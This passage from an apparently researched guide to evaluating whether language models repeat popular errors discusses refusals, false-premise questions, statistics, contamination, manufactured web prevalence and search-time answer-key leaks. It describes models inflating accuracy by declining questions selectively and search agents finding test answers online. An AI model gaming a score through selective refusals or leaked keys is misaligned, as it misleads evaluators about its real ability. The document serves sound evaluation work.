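| Plain question | In February 2025, could a tenant in Germany email an objection to the end of a lease on grounds of hardship? |
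| What most people say | Do most websites say that a tenant in Germany could do this by email in February 2025? |
| What the text says | Did section 574b of the German Civil Code allow this by email in February 2025? |

The authoritative answer is yes. If most websites still say that the tenant must sign a letter, the main patterns would be:

| Plain question | Most people | Text | Likely explanation |
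|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The model knows both answers and follows the text |
| No | No | Yes | It knows the text but gives the popular answer unless the question names the text |
| No | No | No | It has not learned the text, or attributes the popular answer to it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It does not know that the popular answer is common, or the count of websites is wrong |

The second row matters most to ordinary users. Suppose the smallest model has an s of 0.20 on both the plain question and the question about the text, while the largest has 0.25 on the first and 0.90 on the second. Scale would have improved recall of the statute but hardly changed the answer that most people receive. This comparison would also have been useful in the drug-label study, where accuracy on contraindications rose little with model size.

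Mentioning a statute could also act as a hint. A model may have learned that questions citing a law tend to have surprising answers, and switch its answer without knowing the law. If so, it will also switch to the wrong answer on some control items.

The question about most people has a different weakness. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models often correct a user's stated false belief instead of acknowledging that the user holds it. Similarly, a model asked what most websites say may reply with what is true. Testers should therefore check its answers against the measured q and put each prompt in a separate conversation so that one answer does not influence the next.

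### Refusals

The share s leaves out refusals and unrelated errors, so a model can raise it by declining to answer. Suppose a model would give the authoritative answer to 40 of 100 questions and the popular answer to 60. If it declines 30 of those 60, s rises from 0.40 to 40/70, or 0.57, although the model gives no more correct answers.

Testers should therefore report refusals and other errors alongside s for each model size. They can then repeat the test, instructing the models to choose an answer. If the larger model's advantage disappears, that advantage came from declining more selectively. Selective refusal may still be useful to the public, but it is not evidence that the model has learned more correct answers.

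A base model and its assistant are also likely to differ in what they refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that post-training changed the internal pattern associated with refusal but left the one associated with truthfulness very similar.

### Questions that assume the error

People who believe a popular error often build it into their question. A tenant might ask, "Where should I sign my objection?" instead of asking whether a signature is necessary. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a collection of questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. The tested models answered those questions as fluently as the others.

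Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, built EchoMist, a test made of questions that take a false claim for granted. They drew the claims from chatbot conversations and social media, and also asked models about them directly for comparison. Llama-3.1-70B judged 81.8% of claims correctly in a multiple-choice check, but reinforced the false claim in 57% of its answers to questions that assumed it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, did so in 25.8%.

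Ignorance probably doesn't explain all of Llama's errors. Half the claims in the multiple-choice check were true, so even if all the model's mistakes had been on false claims, it would have misjudged only about 36% of the false ones. But the two figures come from different formats, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Larger models generally did better in EchoMist, but another study shows that the apparent effect of size can depend on wording. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims at five levels of presupposition. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3 models at the weakest and strongest levels.

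| Parameters | Reasoning | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Off | 74.7% | 36.5% |
| 32 billion | Off | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| 8 billion | On | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| 32 billion | On | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The larger model had no advantage at the weakest level. At the strongest level, it was 10 points ahead without reasoning and slightly behind with reasoning. A scaling test should therefore use neutral questions for the main regression and separately score questions that assume the error.

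The test also needs questions with true assumptions. Guo and colleagues used these to test their proposed remedies, because a model that disputes every assumption would do well on questions with false assumptions but would wrongly correct users whose assumptions are true.

### How many items and answers

With 300 items and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends almost 6 points either way. Comparing two models' answers item by item can be more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because models tend to get the same items wrong.

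*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. The table shows its results for two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. As in Miller's example, item difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Items | One sampled answer each | Five sampled answers each | Exact probabilities |
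|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.8 points | 6.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |

On items where q is 0.2, increasing b from 1 to 2 lowers s by 14 points, which a test with 300 items could detect. Increasing a from 0 to 0.3 raises s by only 5 points, so detecting a small preference for correctness requires closer to 1,000 items.

A tester can get exact probabilities from an open model if the answer is a single word such as "yes". Otherwise, the tester has to sample several answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model gives only its most probable answer, so frequency matching would look like extreme amplification of the majority.

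The six items made by asking one question in two directions with three prompts are not independent, and neither are ten questions about one statute. In three reading and mathematics tests that Miller examined, accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3.

A paired bootstrap can account for these links when comparing a small model with a large one:

1. Draw source documents at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
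2. Keep all the questions about each document, with both models' answers.
3. Fit the line for each model and record the differences in a and b.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single statistical model that can compare more than two sizes at once and accounts for groups of related questions. Neither method makes up for having few language models. The four families in Smith and colleagues' main analysis had only three to six sizes each, so a trend in one family is weak evidence about scale in general.

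### Several checkpoints per size

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy can swing suddenly during training, so each model size needs to be tested at several checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found that tests with unstable scores across a model's final checkpoints also tended to have unstable scores when the researchers retrained the model from different random starting values. Testing several checkpoints can therefore help estimate how much a result depends on chance in training, without retraining the model. Averaging scores across checkpoints also improved predictions of how larger models would perform.

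The checkpoints should not be too close together, because they could all fall in the same temporary dip. Ten consecutive checkpoints from late in Pythia's training cover only about 20 billion tokens, and the most dramatic dip that Wen and colleagues reported, in a different model, appeared and disappeared within about 40 billion.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Change as models grow | s when q = 0.2 | s when q = 0.8 | Interpretation |
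|---|---|---|---|
| b rises from 0 to 1, a stays at 0 | 0.50 to 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.80 | Larger models have learned how common each answer is |
| b rises from 1 to 2, a stays at 0 | 0.20 to 0.06 | 0.80 to 0.94 | Scale favours prevalence |
| a rises from 0 to 2, b stays at 1 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.80 to 0.97 | Scale favours correctness, but prevalence still matters |
| a rises from 0 to 2, b falls from 1 to 0 | 0.20 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.88 | Scale favours correctness, and prevalence stops mattering |
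| a falls from 0 to −1, b stays at 1 | 0.20 to 0.08 | 0.80 to 0.60 | Larger models increasingly favour the answer that contradicts the text, even where it is rare |

If some answers in the key are swapped, the results could resemble the second row, because a better model would lose marks on those contradictions while improving on the controls, and b would appear to rise. An expert should recheck the items that lower the line most before anyone concludes that scale favours prevalence.

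A single line fitted to all items could also hide opposite trends. A researcher could test the earlier predictions about each type of error by fitting separate lines for copied and varied errors, and for errors on casual and professional-looking pages.

U-shaped scaling would look like the first row followed by the third, with b rising at small model sizes and a rising only at larger ones. On specialist topics, a may not start to rise until models are much larger than any in the Pythia family. A study limited to Pythia could then find that larger models repeat popular errors more often, and miss the recovery at still larger sizes.

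## How do leaks, debunking and web search distort the results?

A model can do well on a test of popular errors without being any better at telling correct answers from common ones. Its training text may have included the test, or websites may have corrected the errors since the test came out. Its developer may have trained it against the best-known myths. It may also look the answer up online. Each of these has its own telltale sign and its own remedy:

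| Distortion | Telltale sign | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | Scores fall when the wording changes | Private items | Outsiders cannot check the answer key |
| Debunked myths | A new count gives a higher support share (q) | Recount q for each new model | Tens of thousands of pages to classify |
| Training against famous myths | The assistant improves on famous myths but not on obscure ones | Add obscure myths with a similar q | They are hard to find, and few pages discuss them |
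| Web search | Answers change when search is off | Test from memory, or with a fixed set of documents | Neither matches how people use the product |

### Leaked questions

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or their answers before the test. Reading a statute in training doesn't count as contamination, because the test is meant to measure whether the model learned the statute.

Suppose a frequency-matching model has memorised the answers to a quarter of the items. It gives the authoritative answer 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40% of the time where q is 0.2, and 85% of the time where q is 0.8. A line through those two points has a = 0.66 and b = 0.77, which looks like a preference for correctness. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so the apparent preference would also grow with size, even within a family of models trained on the same text.

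One way to look for leaks is to show a model only the answer choices and ask it to reconstruct the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with medical exams, and the strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably explains little of their scores. The method is only a rough guide, since a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive choices, and a failure doesn't prove that it never saw the question.

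The method cannot work on yes-or-no items, because the choices are always the same. A tester could instead give a base model the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A tester could also reword each item and compare the scores. An expert has to approve every new version, because a small change, such as removing the brand name from a question about doxycycline, can alter the correct answer.

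Test authors can also put a canary string, a unique random code, in every file they publish. Developers can search for the code and leave those files out of training, and a model that can complete the code was almost certainly trained on one of them. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they depend on developers' cooperation, and the code is lost when someone copies only the question into a forum post.

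### When the correct answer becomes common

An item can also stop working without a leak. Suppose 20 pages give the authoritative answer and 80 give the popular one, so q is 0.2. Newspapers then cover the mistake, adding 60 pages with the authoritative answer, and q rises to 80/160, or 0.5. A frequency-matching model trained on the new text would give the authoritative answer 50% of the time instead of 20%. A tester still using the old count would wrongly conclude that newer models resist popular errors better. Articles about the test's results could also raise q if they explain the errors.

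*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* suggests that published corrections help models reject false claims. The study collected 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications from influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They also echoed the vocabulary of corrections published before developers collected the models' training text, which suggests that the effect came from training. However, fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, which would explain part of the gap.

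The same study reports that a single fact-check can move a model from hedging to outright rejection. If so, one prominent correction may affect a model's answers much more than its share of the pages would suggest. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation both before and after it published its checks. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news story about research on "negation neglect", reports that models absorbed false statements even when the training text clearly labelled them as false. A page that repeats a myth to correct it may therefore teach some of the myth, so it would be sensible to count such pages separately from those that simply state the correct answer.

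Researchers can correct for this by recounting q in text from about when each developer collected its model's training data. If 100 sampled pages per item yield about 40 that take a side, a 300-item test requires classifying 30,000 pages for every recount. Models trained on the same text, such as the Pythia models, need only one count, because any corrections in that text reached models of every size equally.

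### Prevalence can be manufactured

The popular answer can also become more common, sometimes because someone spreads it on purpose. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, describe a group of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Their employer, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

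The number of articles is good evidence that one organisation can make a claim look widespread, but much weaker evidence of what models learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched the Common Crawl web archive and found only 37 English-language Pravda articles as of November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots NewsGuard tested in early 2025 therefore probably found most of the claims by searching the web.

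The 33% figure may also be too high for ordinary use. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a separate study that put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Both studies were about news, so they don't show whether anyone is spreading false drug advice or tax information in the same way. A company selling supplements would have an obvious motive to do so.

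Mass-produced pages can badly distort the support share, q. Suppose 40 pages give the authoritative answer and 10 give the popular one, and someone then publishes 200 copies of one article repeating the error. q falls from 0.80 to 0.16 if every copy is counted, but only to 0.78 if duplicates are counted once. A large gap between the two figures, or a sudden jump from one monthly crawl to the next, is a reason to check who owns the pages.

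Pages archived by Common Crawl may still never reach a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. Pages from a Chinese network were archived without their text, which loads only when a browser runs the page's code. A researcher who counted pages in a browser would therefore include text that was not available to a model trained on the crawl.

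### Training against famous myths

Developers fix the failures that people notice. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google still had the summaries switched off for those queries in July 2025, according to *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025). After *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, Microsoft stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had shared with it, and Google said some of its responses had already changed.

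Those companies changed how individual queries were handled, and we can't tell what the underlying model has learned from the fact that a summary no longer appears. Post-training can have a similar but broader effect if its examples include well-known misconceptions. Recent TruthfulQA scores may be higher because of this, but developers rarely publish enough about their training examples for outsiders to tell.

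A tester can compare how much successive models improve on famous and obscure myths, as in this invented example:

| | Famous myths | Obscure myths |
|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 50% | 40% |
| Newer assistant | 85% | 50% |
| Improvement | 35 points | 10 points |

The extra 25 points on famous myths are unlikely to reflect a general improvement. They could still come from debunking, since people correct famous myths more often. To rule that out, the two groups need a similar q in the newer model's training text. The base models can also help separate the explanations. The cause is probably the training text if the newer base model shows the same extra improvement, and more likely post-training if only the assistant does.

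The main difficulty is finding enough obscure myths. An error about a little-read part of a tax code might come up on only 15 pages, and 3 correct pages out of 15 give a very rough estimate of q. Publishing a myth in a test also makes it less obscure.

### When the model can search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their answers, and therefore the test results, may depend more on a few retrieved pages than on what the model learned in training. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, after they had adopted live search. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

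That leaves 51% of responses in 2024 and 65% in 2025 that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer, so the chatbots became more likely to give good answers as well as false ones. Excluding refusals, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, which is only about half of the apparent rise. The claims also differed between the two years. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the audit pooled neutral questions with leading ones and with prompts designed to get around safeguards, so neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary users.

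More recent chatbots seem to do better. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false state-backed stories. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

With search, one page can outweigh many. A digital literacy expert told NPR that a chatbot had found the only existing refutation of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. A single false page can also lead a model to the wrong answer. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) added one fabricated news article to the material that four models used to forecast events, which flipped their decisions in about 52% of cases. When asked directly, the models labelled 98% of the fabricated articles fake, but they also labelled 46% of the genuine passages fake, so these labels were of little use. Forecasts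 may be unusually easy to sway, because a new report about an unsettled event ought to carry some weight. A false page should have less effect when the answer is set by a statute in force.

### How models choose between sources

The SMeL Test examines this choice more directly. Ahdritz and Kleiman had a model write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven kinds of source, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. Since the subjects did not exist, a model could not answer from memory. Each document carried a web address or other label showing its source, and the instructions told the models to disregard untrustworthy ones. The table shows how often three models failed, averaged over the combinations of sources:

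| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only relevant document is untrustworthy | 99.5% | 51.8% | 99.7% |
| Give the reliable document's answer when two conflict | 20.3% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable document | 40.8% | 23.2% | 54.0% |

OpenAI's o3 usually picked the better of two conflicting documents, but almost always repeated a bad document when it had no other. For popular errors, whether the search finds the authoritative text may therefore matter more than whether the model can recognise it. Some failures on the second task were refusals to answer, which were particularly common for Gemini.

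Larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters meaningfully beat the 4-billion version in only one category of the second task, and Llama 3 was arguably worse at 70 billion than at 8 billion. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better. When asked, all the models could identify which sources were more reliable, but they did not consistently apply that distinction.

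These results are from 2025, and the strongest models have changed since then. The SMeL Test also contrasts sources much more starkly than most specialist questions do, since it includes fan fiction, while a specialist question might require choosing between a drug label and a cancer hospital's leaflet. It counts Wikipedia as a reliable source, but in a test of popular errors Wikipedia would often be the source of the popular answer. Gemini's failure rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0% on pairs of real news articles, which were more similar in style.

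The simplest remedy is to turn web search off, and a study of what models learn from training text should do so. However, some products don't allow this, and tests without search reveal little about the answers their users receive. A second run could give every model the same saved documents, with one authoritative text and a varying number of popular pages. If a model's answer changes when the tester increases the number of popular pages from one to nine, repetition is influencing it.

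Saved documents are also safer than a live search limited by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested searches meant to exclude anything after a cutoff date. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, for example because someone had updated an old article. A tester trying to recreate the web as it was before a statute changed would have the same problem.

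### When the search finds the answer key

A model with web access can also find the test itself, a problem that Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. On three widely used tests, search-based systems found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3% of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell once the researchers blocked the site.

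Blocking one site is not enough, because people copy questions to exam-preparation sites, forums and study guides. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for three levels of leak in medical tests:

| Leak | How they detected it |
|---|---|
| A search result points to the test | Matching web addresses against known dataset and exam sites |
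| A page contains the question's wording without the answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text shared with the question |
| A page reveals the answer | Asking another model to read the page |

Of the three, only web search consistently helped. In MedMCQA, a test from Indian medical entrance exams, the system studied found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% just before it opened a page that gave the answer and 79% just after. On one set with human labels, the method for detecting these leaks missed about one in six and raised no false alarms.

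Leaks may barely raise a score, even when they are frequent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It reran those questions with the leaks blocked, and the model still got 8 right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

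In a test of popular errors, a matching passage is not enough to prove a leak. A model that opens section 574b of the German Civil Code is doing what a careful reader would do, but a page that contains both the test item and its answer is a leak. Distinguishing the two cases requires a log of the pages the model opened, and commercial products often show only a summary and some links.

### Why fresh items bring a problem of their own

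One defence against leaks is to write items about events too recent to appear in any training text. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. Without search, every system scored below 2%. These scores are good evidence against leaks, but questions about such recent events cannot measure what a model learned in training.

Recent amendments and label changes have the same drawback. Since January 2025, German tenants may object by email. A model whose training text ends in mid-2024 will answer that the tenant must sign a letter, which was correct until the change. This answer looks like a popular error but is only out of date. If the largest model in a family also has the newest training text, it will do better on this item for reasons unrelated to its size.

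Waiting to test models on a rule change helps only partly. Right after the change, most pages still give the old rule, so even if a model's training text includes the new one, it may appear there only a few times. By the time enough pages mention the change, a published item about it may have leaked. Items about recent changes should therefore stay private, and the tester should leave out any model whose training text predates the change. Asking about one date before the change and one after also helps.

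A new question about an old provision is a better option for most items. The question can't have leaked, and every model has had years of text from which to learn the rule. Writing such questions takes more of an expert's time than picking changes from a register, and popular errors about old provisions are more likely to have been debunked.

The SMeL Test avoids leaks in another way. Its facts are invented, so researchers can generate new documents whenever they need them. A program can reword a real popular error, but it cannot generate new ones, because an error is popular only if people already repeat it.

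### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping items private protects them from most leaks, but outsiders then can't check the answer key for mistakes, and faulty keys are common even in expert tests. Secrecy can also reduce a test's use. The official test answers for MedMCQA are hidden, so researchers can get a score only by submitting to a leaderboard. Nananukul and Kejriwal, like earlier researchers, instead used the validation questions, which anyone can download. Privacy is also never complete, because testing a commercial model sends the questions to its developer, even if the answers stay secret.

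For a test of 1,000 items, a reasonable compromise would be to publish 300 chosen at random, with all their supporting evidence, and keep the other 700 private. Anyone could then check the published keys and estimate the error rate in the rest. Independent lawyers and pharmacists could inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the private file. When they release the items, readers can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed the file.

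The split between public and private items would also help detect leaks, because a model that has memorised the public items should do better on them than on the private ones. But with scores near 50%, a gap of up to about 7 points could easily be chance, so this comparison would reveal only large leaks. The public items would also need replacing every year or so, and each replacement needs two experts and a new count of q.
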